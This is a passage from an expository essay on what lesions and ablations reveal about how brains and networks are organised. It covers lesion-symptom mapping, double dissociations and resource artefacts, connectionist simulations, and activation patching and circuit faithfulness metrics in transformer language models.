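Mah and colleagues then defined a hypothetical deficit that depended on two areas, one in the frontal lobe and one in the parietal lobe. Researchers had proposed these areas as the sites of spatial neglect, a condition in which patients ignore one side of space. The standard analysis placed the deficit mostly outside both areas, in the superior temporal gyrus, where a published study had placed neglect. The published result could therefore have come from damage to other areas, though Mah and colleagues caution that this doesn't show the two proposed areas are the right ones.

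A statistical model that considered all the voxels together found both areas in this simulation. Such a model can use patients whose damage departs from the usual pattern. If 10 of the 60 patients without the deficit in the example above had lost B alone, B would still look more important than either half of A in separate tests, but a model of all three could use those 10 patients to rule B out. If B is never damaged without A, no method can separate their effects. Mah and colleagues also warn that the approach needs hundreds or thousands of patients and may not work when a function depends on more than two areas.

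Nachev (2014), in *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis*, replied to a commentary on this work that the main problem is the shape of the damage, and that this problem would arise even if every function had a single location. Later simulations support the general claim. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* (2024) compared two methods that test areas separately with two that consider them together, and found smaller errors when areas were considered together. But even a better method needs enough patients with damage in each area. *Lesion locations are associated with cognitive impairment after ischemic stroke* (2025), which covered 522 young adults, excluded damage in the territories of the anterior and posterior cerebral arteries from its analysis because it was too rare.

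Some researchers no longer look for a single brain area behind each symptom. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* (2023) points out that amnesia, for example, can follow damage outside the hippocampus, the area most associated with memory. Researchers try to explain such cases with *lesion network mapping*. They look up each patient's damaged area on a standard map of brain connections made from healthy people, then search for a network that all the damaged areas share. Researchers have used the results to choose targets for brain stimulation.

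In January 2026, Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues published a critique of lesion network mapping in *Nature Neuroscience*, after analysing more than 200 studies. СЕГА's *Ключово изследване на мозъка се оказа с проблеми*, a Bulgarian news report, says they found nearly identical networks for many disorders, and even for randomly generated lesions, because the method keeps returning general features of the same standard map. A region strongly connected to almost every other, for example, will seem to belong to the network for almost any disorder. The psychiatrist Sophia Frangou commented in Skipr's *Kritische Nederlandse wetenschappers tonen denkfout aan in 'Lesion Network Mapping'* that the areas proposed for treatment may have nothing to do with the disease.

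Distributed explanations could still be right despite these problems. *Beyond one-to-one mappings* (2026) proposes modelling brain damage and symptoms together as a multilayer network, in which one symptom could depend on many parts of the brain. Random lesions would be a useful test of any such model, because the model should not produce a convincing network for a disorder that doesn't exist.

### Necessity and sufficiency

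Neuroscientists often call a brain area "necessary and sufficient" for a behaviour if silencing it stops the behaviour and activating it produces the behaviour, respectively. In *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*, published in The Transmitter, Grace Lindsay objects that these words mean more than the experiments can show. An area in the brainstem might trigger a mouse's cries, but the mouse also needs lungs and vocal cords. Within the brain, the effect of activating an area depends on the state of all the circuits between it and the muscles, which the experimenter usually hasn't measured. The area is at most sufficient given those conditions. Motojiro Yoshihara and Motoyuki Yoshihara have suggested saying "indispensable and inducing" instead.

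Claims of necessity have a similar problem, though they are easier to refute than to establish. If an area is strictly necessary for a behaviour, the behaviour never occurs without it, so one finch singing its normal song without Nif refutes the claim that Nif is necessary for that song. Silencing Nif with muscimol can't establish the claim, however many finches fail to sing, because they might all sing two days after a lesion. Calling Nif "indispensable" doesn't avoid this difficulty, since that is true in the first hour but no longer true by the second day.

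Clinicians make a related mistake when they infer the location of damage from a symptom. After researchers linked damage in Broca's area to trouble producing speech, some assumed that anyone with the same trouble must have damage there. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* (2023) explains that if speech depends on a distributed system, the symptom shows only that some part of the system is damaged. A surgeon who spares one speech area therefore can't promise normal speech if the operation removes tissue elsewhere.

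None of these critics recommends giving up perturbation, and the alternatives are weaker. A brain scan can show that an area is active while someone speaks, but the area might be active because the person hears their own voice. Gregory thought imaging had the same problem he had found with lesions, because activity in one place still has to be related to what the whole brain is doing. Damage at least shows that changing the area can change the behaviour. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* describes this causal evidence as the main strength of lesion studies, but notes that patients are not randomly assigned to their injuries and may have had earlier strokes or other impairments.

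*From Action to Cognition* defends lesion studies on different grounds. It argues that their main contribution has been to separate mental functions from one another, often by double dissociation, which doesn't require knowing exactly where the damage is. This answers the complaint about misplaced functions but not Gregory's objection, since a damaged brain is still a modified system even when the location of the damage doesn't matter.

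### Combining interventions

The result of a single intervention fits several explanations, but a planned series of interventions can rule some of them out. The table shows what to expect in the simplest cases, and "practice" there means practice at the task after the lesion.

| Role of the part | Temporary silencing | Lesion, tested at once | Lesion, tested later without practice | Lesion, tested later after practice |
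|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | normal | normal | normal | normal |
| Keeps other parts in working order, and they can adjust | impaired | impaired | normal | normal |
| Does work that other parts can learn to do | impaired | impaired | impaired | normal |
| Does work that nothing can replace | impaired | impaired | impaired | impaired |

Otchy and colleagues chose learned skills because of the results in the third column. An animal can hardly avoid practising basic movements after a lesion, but an experimenter can stop a rat from practising a lever task by withholding the lever. Each rat also kept its own paw movements from before the lesion, so the rats probably had not found a new way to do the task.

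The results in these rows are still not conclusive. Removing a radio's power supply would produce the result in the last row, because nothing in the set can adjust to the loss. A substitute that needs no practice, like the Emilins in the zebrafish, would produce the result in the second row. A backup that took over instantly would produce the result in the first, and only removing both parts would reveal it. Fast silencing can also change the rest of the system. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment by Trouche and colleagues, who used light to silence a small group of hippocampal neurons that had been active in a place where mice received cocaine. Other neurons that had been quiet became active while the light was on.

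Graded interventions address other doubts, such as whether the current used to destroy Nif disturbed HVC directly. In many of the 11 birds, the electrodes destroyed only part of Nif, and the changes in HVC closely tracked how much of Nif was gone, with correlations of about −0.9. An unspecific effect of the current would not explain that. Graded doses of a drug are harder to interpret. When Otchy and colleagues gave two rats two and four times the usual volume of muscimol, the rats earned no rewards, but a larger volume also spreads further. *What can we learn from inactivation studies* describes how silencing too much tissue exaggerates an area's role, while silencing too little can hide it.

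The timing of a lesion relative to training also matters. The rats that pressed the lever normally without motor cortex had learned the task before the lesion, whereas rats that lose motor cortex before training don't acquire the skill. A laboratory that operated only on trained rats would have found no role for motor cortex, even though rats need it to learn the skill.

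## What single and double dissociations show

Losing motor cortex impairs a rat's ability to learn the lever task but not its ability to perform the task once learned. When damage impairs one task and spares another, researchers call the pattern a *single dissociation*. It suggests but does not prove that the two tasks depend on different parts of the brain. A *double dissociation* adds a case with the opposite pattern. The scores below are invented.

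| | Task A (% correct) | Task B (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 95 | 95 |
| Patient 1 | 94 | 50 |
| Patient 2 | 52 | 93 |

Either patient alone shows a single dissociation, and the two together show a double dissociation. Psychologists have often treated a double dissociation as the best evidence brain damage can provide for separate modules.

### From brain areas to mental components

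Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955 while discussing the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain. The philosopher Martin Davies reconstructs Teuber's reasoning in *Double Dissociation*. Damage to both temporal lobes makes it harder to tell objects apart by sight. If the same patients can still tell objects apart by touch, the temporal lobes might be specifically visual. Or they might serve both senses, with vision more vulnerable to damage.

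Karl Lashley's maze experiments gave Teuber reason to worry about this. Lashley had reported that rats lost their way in a complex maze after damage to more than 15% of the cortex, wherever the damage was, but could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as 50%. A rat that had lost 30% would therefore show a single dissociation between the mazes, although Lashley thought the whole cortex served both.

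Teuber asked for a second patient, with damage in a different place, who had trouble with touch but not with vision. He called this combination "conclusive proof", which was too strong. Lawrence Weiskrantz later called the argument pragmatic and said its conclusion did not follow with logical certainty.

From the 1960s, researchers in the new field of cognitive neuropsychology dropped the requirement that the damage be in different places, because they wanted to know how the mind is organised, regardless of where in the brain its functions are located. Two of their best-known patients were HM and KF. After surgeons removed parts of his temporal lobes, HM could no longer commit new events to long-term memory, but he could repeat six digits in order. KF, who had a head injury, could recall only the first of two digits, yet he learned new pairs of words normally.

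The leading theory of the time could explain HM but not KF. It held that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory, so poor short-term memory should have impaired long-term memory too. When the psychologist Tim Shallice first heard about KF, he replied that such a patient was theoretically impossible. The two cases persuaded many researchers that information can also reach long-term memory without passing through the store people use to repeat digits.

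This conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first, which Max Coltheart calls *subtractivity*, is that brain damage can remove components or connections but can't add new ones. It is a version of constancy. The second, *universality*, is that all healthy people have the same arrangement of components. Researchers need it because they are comparing two different people, HM and KF.

### One resource, two tasks

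In his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*, Shallice examined when damage to a single system can produce a dissociation. Suppose two tasks, A and B, draw on one resource, r, which is 1 in a healthy person and falls with damage. Let accuracy be min(1, 2r) on task A and r on task B.

| r | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
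| 0.25 | 50% | 25% |

At r = 0.5 the patient is perfect on A and gets half of B wrong. This happens because B needs more of the resource, not because the tasks use separate parts. Shallice called such patterns *resource artefacts*. His example is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, which few people would take as evidence of a separate reading system for rare words.

In this system nobody can do better on B than on A, so a patient who did would rule it out, but would not rule out every system with one resource. In another such system, accuracy on B is still r, but accuracy on A is 3r − 0.8, limited to the range from 0 to 1. Accuracy on A then stays at 1 under mild damage but drops sharply under severe damage.

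| | r | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild damage | 0.7 | 100% | 70% |
| Severe damage | 0.3 | 10% | 30% |

The mildly damaged patient is better at A than at B, and the severely damaged one is better at B than at A. This double dissociation comes from a single resource. The sign of this is that the severely damaged patient does worse on both tasks than the mildly damaged one.

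Shallice therefore recommended comparing the patients with each other on each task. In a *crossover*, patient 1 does better than patient 2 on task A and worse on task B. No single resource that helps both tasks can produce this. Let f(r) and g(r) be the accuracy on A and B of a patient with amount r of the resource, and suppose that neither ever falls as r rises. If f(r₁) > f(r₂), then r₁ > r₂, so g(r₁) ≥ g(r₂) and patient 1 can't do worse on B. HM and KF show a crossover, since HM was much better at repeating digits and KF was much better at learning new material.

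### What a crossover leaves open

A crossover shows that one shared resource isn't enough to explain the results, but it doesn't show that each task has its own module. Suppose two components with resources p and q both take part in both tasks, and accuracy is min(p, 2q) on A and min(2p, q) on B, with a ceiling of 1.

| Damage | p | q | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
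| First component half lost | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Second component half lost | 1 | 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| Either component wholly lost | | | 0% | 0% |

The two half-damaged patients show a perfect crossover. The system does have two separable components, but each task requires both. An investigator would probably make the mistake of naming each component after a task, calling one the module for A and the other the module for B.

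A double dissociation can occur in a system without separate parts. Shallice pointed out that damage to the visual system can leave one patient able to see at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and another able to see at 15 but not at 9. Their scores doubly dissociate, but the cells that handle the two positions belong to one continuous map and do the same kind of work.

A crossover can even come from a single quantity, provided that raising it helps one task and harms the other. Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, built a network like this. It repeatedly computes

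x(n+1) = λ · x(n) · (1 − x(n−1)),

and draws a picture by plotting each value against the previous one. If λ, which sets the strength of feedback, is below 2, the points form a spiral. If it is above 2, they form a loop. The healthy network uses 1.95 to draw spirals and 2.05 to draw loops. Damage multiplies both settings by the same factor.

| Damage multiplies λ by | Setting for spirals | Setting for loops | Result |
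|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no damage) | 1.95 | 2.05 | draws both |
| 0.95 | 1.85 | 1.95 | draws only spirals |
| 1.05 | 2.05 | 2.15 | draws only loops |

Shallice had doubted that a double dissociation could occur in a *distributed* network, in which many units share every task and no single one matters much. Ganis and Chater built such a network by replacing each unit in a simpler version with a group of units and each connection with a family of connections. An injury that destroys more excitatory than inhibitory connections reduces feedback, and the network loses its loops, while one that destroys more inhibitory connections increases feedback, and the network loses its spirals.

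They acknowledge that one example doesn't show that realistic networks behave this way. They also suggest testing whether people can do two tasks at once. A network with one feedback setting can't draw loops and spirals simultaneously, so people who can do two tasks at once are unlikely to be using a network like this for both. Failing to do so proves little, because nobody can draw a loop and a spiral with the same hand at once, however the brain is organised.

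### Reversed association

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations. They proposed looking instead for a *reversed association*, a pattern across at least three cases in which scores on two tasks rise and fall together between some cases but move in opposite directions between others.

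| | Task A (% correct) | Task B (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 90 | 50 |
| Patient 2 | 50 | 90 |
| Patient 3 | 40 | 40 |

Patients 1 and 2 each do better than the other on one task, so different amounts of a single resource that helps both tasks can't explain their scores. They could still differ in something like feedback, which helps A and harms B. But patient 3 is worse than patient 2 at both tasks, which rules that out too. If the patients differed just in a quantity that only ever helps A and harms B, anyone worse than patient 2 at A would be at least as good as patient 2 at B.

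Therefore, if raising a quantity always pushes a given task in the same direction, explaining all three patients takes at least two quantities. These could be the strength of feedback and the amount of random noise in one network, so they don't have to belong to different modules, or to modules at all. A single quantity could also be enough if its effects changed direction partway, so that too much and too little both did harm.

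The reversed association is still an improvement because it shows exactly which class of explanation the data rule out. Kadlec and van Rooij found the debate over double dissociations somewhat confused, and in *Beyond Existence* they adopted Dunn and Kirsner's framework for that kind of clarity.

### The wrong modules

Even a modular system can produce a double dissociation that points to modules it doesn't have. Chater and Ganis (1991) showed this in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* with a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one binary digit in a computer's memory. Its seven components, called gates, each perform one simple logical operation. An AND gate, for example, outputs a 1 only when both its inputs are 1.

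They described the two digits as the letters a and b, and gave the circuit two tasks. When a control signal is on, the circuit repeats each letter as it arrives ("repetition"). When the signal is off, it keeps producing the last letter and ignores new ones ("rehearsal"). They worked out the effect of cutting each wire in turn, and of each of several faults a gate could develop.

Five lesions abolished repetition alone, nine abolished rehearsal alone, and sixteen abolished both. As far as the circuit divides at all, one half admits or blocks the incoming letter, the other half stores the current one, and both tasks use both halves. A psychologist who had only the lesion results might instead draw one box for repetition, another for rehearsal and a third that chooses between them, none of which matches a part of the circuit.

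The five lesions that spared rehearsal show how this happens. The damaged circuit repeated letters correctly until the first b and then produced only b's. It had lost the ability to change from b back to a, which it needs to repeat a sequence but not to hold a single letter. The lesions therefore impaired only one of the tasks, although no "repetition module" was involved.

Two other lesions made the output alternate endlessly between a and b during rehearsal, and one of them also made the circuit output b for every a and a for every b during repetition. The box diagram does not readily explain either effect. Scoring each task only as passed or failed would have hidden these errors, which were the best clue that the diagram was wrong.

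The flip-flop also exposes a weakness in reasoning about resources, which treats the state of each component as a single number. An AND gate that receives the letter and the control signal has four possible pairs of inputs. If the gate sticks at 0, its output is still right for three of the four. It is also right for three if the gate ignores the control signal and passes the letter through. By a simple count the two faults are equally severe, even though the first never lets the letter in and the second lets it in regardless of the control signal.

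### Small networks and large ones

Artificial neural networks allowed a more brain-like test, because a researcher can train one on two tasks, damage it and count the errors. The earliest examples were tiny, and Shallice objected that each unit in them mattered far more than a single neuron does in a brain.

In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Bullinaria and Chater (1993) trained networks with 8 input units, 16 units in a hidden layer between input and output, and 8 output units. Each network received a string of eight binary digits and usually had to copy it. If the first four digits were all 1 or all 0, it had to reverse the last three. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 followed the copying rule and 32 were exceptions, which appeared twice as often during training. The table gives the error rates after several kinds of damage to one typical network.

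| Damage | Errors on the rule | Errors on the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| All connections weakened equally | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| One hidden unit removed | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Another hidden unit removed | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| One input connection removed | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Another input connection removed | 41.5% | 0.0% |

Removing one connection from the network mostly spared the rule, and removing another spared the exceptions completely. Bullinaria and Chater attribute this to the network's small size. It had only about twice as many hidden units as the task required, so a few units and connections strongly influenced the output, although none of them did an identifiable job alone. On this explanation, the network didn't have separate modules for the rule and the exceptions, even though the results taken at face value suggest it did.

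The usual statistical test also produced too many false positives. The researchers ran 10,000 comparisons using networks with completely random connections, which had learned neither the rule nor the exceptions. Of these, 85 showed a difference between rule and exceptions that should arise by chance only once in 10,000. When the researchers switched to a task based on whether the number of 1s was odd or even, they found far fewer such differences than chance predicts, so the size of the problem depends on the task.

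In a later study (1995), the same researchers found that the double dissociations disappeared as the networks grew. When damaged, larger networks lost the exceptions and kept the rule, but not the reverse. Bullinaria explains why in a 2005 chapter, *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. Each output unit adds up the signals it receives, and its answer counts as correct if the total is far enough from zero in the right direction, say beyond 2.2. During training, items that follow a rule push the connections the same way, so their totals end up far past this threshold, while exceptions pull against the rule and their totals end up closer to the threshold.

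Suppose the total is 8 for a regular item and 4 for an exception. Damage that halves every signal leaves 4 and 2, and the exception fails. Damage that shrinks all the totals in proportion can't make the regular item fail first. Removing a random share of the connections in a large network has almost this effect, since each makes only a small contribution. In a small network, a single connection may contribute more than the entire total, so removing it can make either kind of item fail.

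Bullinaria compared networks with 30 and 100 hidden units on another set of regular and irregular items, and found many of these oversized contributions in the smaller network but very few in the larger one. He concluded that a trustworthy simulation may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units. This is a serious criticism of small demonstrations on either side of the argument.

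Size doesn't remove the problem entirely, though. In the same chapter, Bullinaria trained a network with 100 hidden units on 200 regular and 20 irregular items, and varied how often the irregular ones appeared. Frequent practice protects an item from damage much as regularity does. When each irregular item appeared roughly 30 times as often as each regular one, the two kinds of protection nearly balanced. Light damage then mostly harmed the regular items, and heavy damage mostly harmed the irregular ones. He obtained a crossover in a fully distributed network by choosing suitable amounts of damage to hidden units and to connections.

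Such a fine balance may arise naturally, because languages tend to make rare irregular words regular or lose them, so the irregular words that survive are mostly common ones, such as "went". A double dissociation between regular and irregular verbs might therefore reflect a balance between regularity and frequency that the experimenter did not control.

### Opposite deficits in one reading network

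The title of David Plaut's 1995 paper on reading, *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, seems to contradict the results from large networks. One patient, CAV, read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while another, PW, read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. A single resource that helps with both kinds of word can't explain these scores, because each patient outperformed the other on one kind.

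Plaut used a network that he and Shallice had trained to read 40 words aloud by mapping letters to meanings and then meanings to speech sounds. It had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds. Connections from the letter units produced a first approximation of a word's meaning. The meaning units also exchanged signals with 10 "clean-up" units, which refined the approximation until it settled. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones.

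Removing 20% of the connections from the letter units to the hidden units severely impaired the network's reading of abstract words but left its reading of concrete words relatively intact. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units impaired its reading of concrete words more. During training, the network had become better at cleaning up concrete words because they had more features, which tended to occur together. It could therefore recover a concrete word from a poor first approximation, while an abstract word depended more on an accurate one. Because concrete words relied more on clean-up, they were more impaired when it was damaged.

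Bullinaria accepts this result and says it doesn't conflict with his own. The forward and clean-up connections contribute to the two kinds of word to different degrees, so damaging each set produces its own single dissociation. In his view, the only disagreement is over whether to call the two locations modules. He suggests, half seriously, that everyone would be less confused if they described their models and stopped using the word "module".

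He is right that the results are compatible, but the dispute isn't only about terminology. Making a first approximation and refining it are distinct jobs, and an experimenter can damage the connections for one without damaging those for the other. The network therefore arguably has two modules, in the modest sense of separately changeable parts with their own jobs. Neither is a module for abstract words or for concrete words, though a researcher would naturally have inferred such modules from the patients. Plaut's network is a working case of the earlier example with resources p and q. The double dissociation was good evidence that the system had more than one part, but it was a poor guide to what those parts did.

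Plaut's simulation was also small, with 10 units in each hidden and clean-up layer. That is well below the size Bullinaria recommends, although his reply doesn't depend on this.

### Rare opposites among many lesions

Plaut damaged two different places, but in 2006 Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow tried a harder case, in which every lesion removed a random sample of connections from the same network. According to Davies, they trained a network to form the plurals of 2,280 English nouns and the past tenses of 946 verbs, 122 of them irregular. It got more than 96% right in every category. They then made 13,720 lesions to copies of the network, each removing a random 1% of its connections.

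Under the strictest definition, performance was intact if it stayed at 95% or more of its original level, and impaired if it dropped to 50% or less. In 126 of the damaged networks, performance was intact on regular verbs and impaired on irregular ones, while in one network the pattern was reversed. Comparing that network with any one of the 126 would show a double dissociation.

Davies says that the study suggests a probability of about 1.3 in a million for a double dissociation in a single-route network. That agrees with the chance that two lesions drawn at random will show the opposite patterns:

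2 × (126 / 13,720) × (1 / 13,720) ≈ 0.0000013.

Such a small number would count heavily against the single-route explanation if researchers drew two patients at random and published whatever they found. But researchers tend to study patients with striking deficits, and the clearest cases become famous. If brain injuries produced the rare pattern as often as these lesions did, a search through 1,000 patients would have about a 7% chance of finding it, and a search through 10,000 would have about a 52% chance. Either search would easily find the common pattern. The relevant figure is therefore the chance of finding at least one such pair among all the patients researchers have examined, and usually nobody knows how many patients that is.

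Counting every patient would help distinguish single-route from modular accounts. Plunkett and Bandelow point out that a single-route account predicts that one pattern will be much more common than the other, while a modular account makes no such prediction. A hundred patients with one pattern and one with the reverse would fit their network rather well, but fifty of each would not. A lopsided count doesn't refute modules, however, since one module might lie where strokes are more common.

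### Evidence to weigh

Results like these led some researchers to conclude that double dissociations mean very little. Davies thinks their argument targets a rule that hardly anyone followed, namely that a double dissociation logically entails separate modules. One counterexample would refute that rule, but no evidence in science entails the theory that explains it. Psychologists still use reaction times even though more than one theory can account for them.

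Davies describes the argument as *inference to the best explanation*, in which researchers list the plausible explanations and choose the best. The list was short when researchers relied on box diagrams. A diagram with a separate box for each task could explain a double dissociation, but one in which both tasks shared every box could not. Neural networks added other plausible explanations. Davies sees this as their real contribution, because researchers now have to weigh the modular explanation against these alternatives.

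Part of that competition is over probability. Let T₂ be a theory with two routes, T₁ a theory with one, and D the double dissociation. Bayes' theorem gives

P(T₂ | D) / P(T₁ | D) = [P(D | T₂) / P(D | T₁)] × [P(T₂) / P(T₁)].

The last ratio is how much more probable T₂ was than T₁ before anyone saw D. If D is ten times as likely under T₂ as under T₁, and the odds of T₂ to T₁ were 1 to 2, the result raises them to 5 to 1. If other evidence had already put the odds at 1 to 50, the same result raises them only to 1 to 5. The double dissociation is equally strong evidence in both cases, but it changes which theory is more probable only in the first.

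To calculate the ratio, researchers need to know how often two-route systems produce double dissociations, as well as how often single-route systems do. Davies suggests giving a two-route network the same kind of random damage. Such damage might rarely produce a double dissociation, even in a network with modules. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network of 400 units in which two modules have 100 units each. If random damage removes half of all the units, each module will lose about 50, and one would extremely rarely survive nearly intact while the other was destroyed. Modules produce clear dissociations only if damage can hit one and miss the other, which is much easier when each occupies its own region.

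This gives Teuber's original requirement a new justification. If two patients with opposite deficits have damage in different places, random variation within a single distributed network becomes a less likely explanation. Plunkett and Bandelow say such evidence strengthens the inference, and Davies agrees. Coltheart disagrees, at least about brain scans. He argues that a theory of the mind makes no predictions about where anything happens in the brain, so no fact about location can confirm or refute it. Davies replies that such a theory also makes no predictions about patients until someone adds assumptions about how brain damage affects the mind, yet Coltheart accepts evidence from patients.

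Chater is more sceptical and concludes that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, can't reliably uncover the structure of the mind. He would judge each case on its merits, together with other experimental and computational evidence. In practice, that is close to what Davies recommends.

When reading aloud, for example, people with *surface dyslexia* have trouble with irregular words and may pronounce "pint" to rhyme with "mint". One such patient, KT, read every regular word and made-up word correctly but only 47% of irregular words. People with *phonological dyslexia* have trouble with made-up words. One patient, WB, read 90% of real words but couldn't read even the simplest made-up ones. Coltheart and others proposed two routes for reading aloud, one that looks up whole words and another that converts letters into sounds by rule.

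In 1989, Mark Seidenberg and Jay McClelland showed that a single network could pronounce more than 97% of the 2,897 regular and irregular words it had been trained on. It was worse than people at made-up words, but a later version did about as well as people. One mechanism can therefore pronounce both irregular and made-up words. But to explain the patients, the network's supporters add a second route through the meanings of words. In their theory, the direct route learns to pronounce made-up words and many irregular ones, and patients whose route through meaning is damaged mispronounce the irregular words that the direct route never mastered.

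Both theories can account for the double dissociation, so researchers have to compare them on other evidence. The network theory explains why people who are losing their knowledge of word meanings often develop surface dyslexia. Coltheart's side attributes this to damage that happens to affect neighbouring brain areas. But some patients have lost much of their knowledge of meanings and still read irregular words normally. Plaut and colleagues reply that people differ in how much they relied on meaning before the injury. Coltheart calls this reply circular and unfalsifiable, because researchers may have no independent evidence of how a patient read beforehand.

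## Ablation in artificial networks: what takes the removed part's place

A researcher who damages an artificial network can keep an intact copy for comparison, which nobody can do with a patient. Many of these experiments now use language models, networks trained to predict how a text continues. The researcher still has to choose what replaces the removed part, and that choice can change the result.

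### Parts that add to a running sum

Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers containing *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and *MLP blocks*, which work on one token at a time. Each MLP block contains thousands of *neurons*, simple units that produce one number each. Every head and block reads the current list and adds its output to it, so the list is a running sum (Li and Subramani, 2026, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*). After the last layer, the network converts the sum into a score for each possible next token.

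Because all the parts share this sum, any part can influence any later one. The models that Li and Subramani studied had 234 to 1,188 heads and blocks, and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

Removing a part from an artificial network means replacing its output with some value, because later parts still calculate with the sum that the output was added to. Leaving out an attention head's output is the same as adding zero. A brain lesion is similar, since dead neurons send no spikes, but in a network the researcher can choose a value other than zero.

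### Four replacements

Researchers mostly choose among four values.

| Replacement | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | everything the part contributed | nothing |
| The part's average over a dataset | whatever varies between inputs | whatever is constant |
| Its value on a random other input | information about the present input | whatever is constant |
| Its value on a matched input | whatever differs between the two inputs | whatever they share |

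Suppose a unit's activity, a, is 5.5 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 4.5 when it is singular. Plural and singular subjects are equally common, so a averages 5. A later unit outputs a − 4, or zero if a − 4 is negative. The table shows what happens when the subject is plural.

| Replacement | a | Later unit's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 1 |
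| Random sentence | 5.5 or 4.5 | 1.5 or 0.5 |
| Same sentence with a singular subject | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Replacing the first unit's output with its average removes only the variation, so the later unit no longer responds differently to singular and plural but otherwise works normally. Zeroing it also removes the constant 5, which the later unit needs to produce any output. If the network needs the later unit for other tasks, those will fail too, and the researcher may wrongly attribute them to the first unit.

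*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) divides a head's output in the same way, into an average and a deviation from it. It zeroes heads to test whether the network depends on them, and treats a large effect only as evidence that it does, not as a measure of what the heads normally do.

The last row of the table is an example of *activation patching*. A common test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should continue with "Mary". The researcher also runs the network on a matched sentence in which Mary gives the apple, so the answer is "John". They take one head's output from the second run, insert it into the first, and measure how far the score for "Mary" falls relative to the score for "John". They can also insert an output from the first run into the second and check whether the score for "Mary" recovers.

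Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use matched inputs in *MIB*, a set of standard tests for such methods, so that each part takes only values it would really produce. They note that the matched input largely defines the task. For example, if the matched sentence replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests how the network prefers the right name to a random name, rather than how it produces the right name.

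A matched value can also push the network towards a particular wrong answer. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) found that matched values lowered accuracy more than zeros or averages did, and called them "actively misleading". Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat zeros, averages and random values as different, uncalibrated doses of one intervention.

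### Estimating the effect without running it

Activation patching takes a separate run for each part, which is slow when there are hundreds of thousands of neurons. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects together by assuming that the output changes in a straight line:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · dm/da,

where a is the part's normal activity, a′ is the replacement, m is the measured output, and dm/da is the slope of m at the normal activity. A single backward calculation through the network gives the slopes for every part.

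In the example, let m be the later unit's output, which has a slope of 1 with respect to a at a = 5.5. For the matched sentence, the estimated effect is (4.5 − 5.5) × 1 = −1, which is correct. For zeroing, the estimate is −5.5, but the true effect is only −1.5 because m stops changing once a falls below 4.

A more careful version averages the slope at several points between the two conditions. As a moves from 5.5 to 0, the slope is 1 for the first 1.5 units and 0 for the remaining 4. The average slope is 1.5/5.5, and multiplying it by −5.5 gives −1.5, the right answer.

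Li and Subramani used this version and a second method, which replaces the slope with a different measure of influence. For each task they collected the highest-scoring heads and blocks into a *circuit*, the set of components supposed to produce the behaviour. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in either. The choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits for two different tasks, both found with the first method, had an overlap of 0.56.

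### How far the replacement changes the circuit

To test a circuit, researchers usually keep its components running and replace everything else. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses averages for this and scores the result as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m(C) is the average performance with only the circuit running, m(M) is that of the whole network, and m(∅) is that of a network with every component replaced. A score of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the whole network. It also runs the opposite test, in which it replaces the circuit itself and checks whether performance falls as low as m(∅). Both scores depend on the replacement, which affects even the baseline.

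*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-tested a well-known circuit for the Mary and John task in GPT-2, an older language model. The original paper had reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the network's preference for the right name when averages replaced the outputs of the other heads. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections between parts instead of whole outputs, the median score rose well above 100%. Using values from random sentences instead of averages lowered the score.

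Miller and colleagues also examined a tiny transformer that software had built directly from a written program, so its workings were known. It calculates what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only each character's position, which is the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero breaks the network, whereas inserting its value from another input changes nothing. The connection therefore belongs to the correct circuit under the first method but not under the second, much as the constant 5 mattered only when the experimenter used zero. They conclude that a researcher can't define the best circuit for a task without specifying the replacement. This is right, but it doesn't make the circuit arbitrary, because the first method identifies everything the network needs and the second identifies only what it needs to tell these inputs apart.

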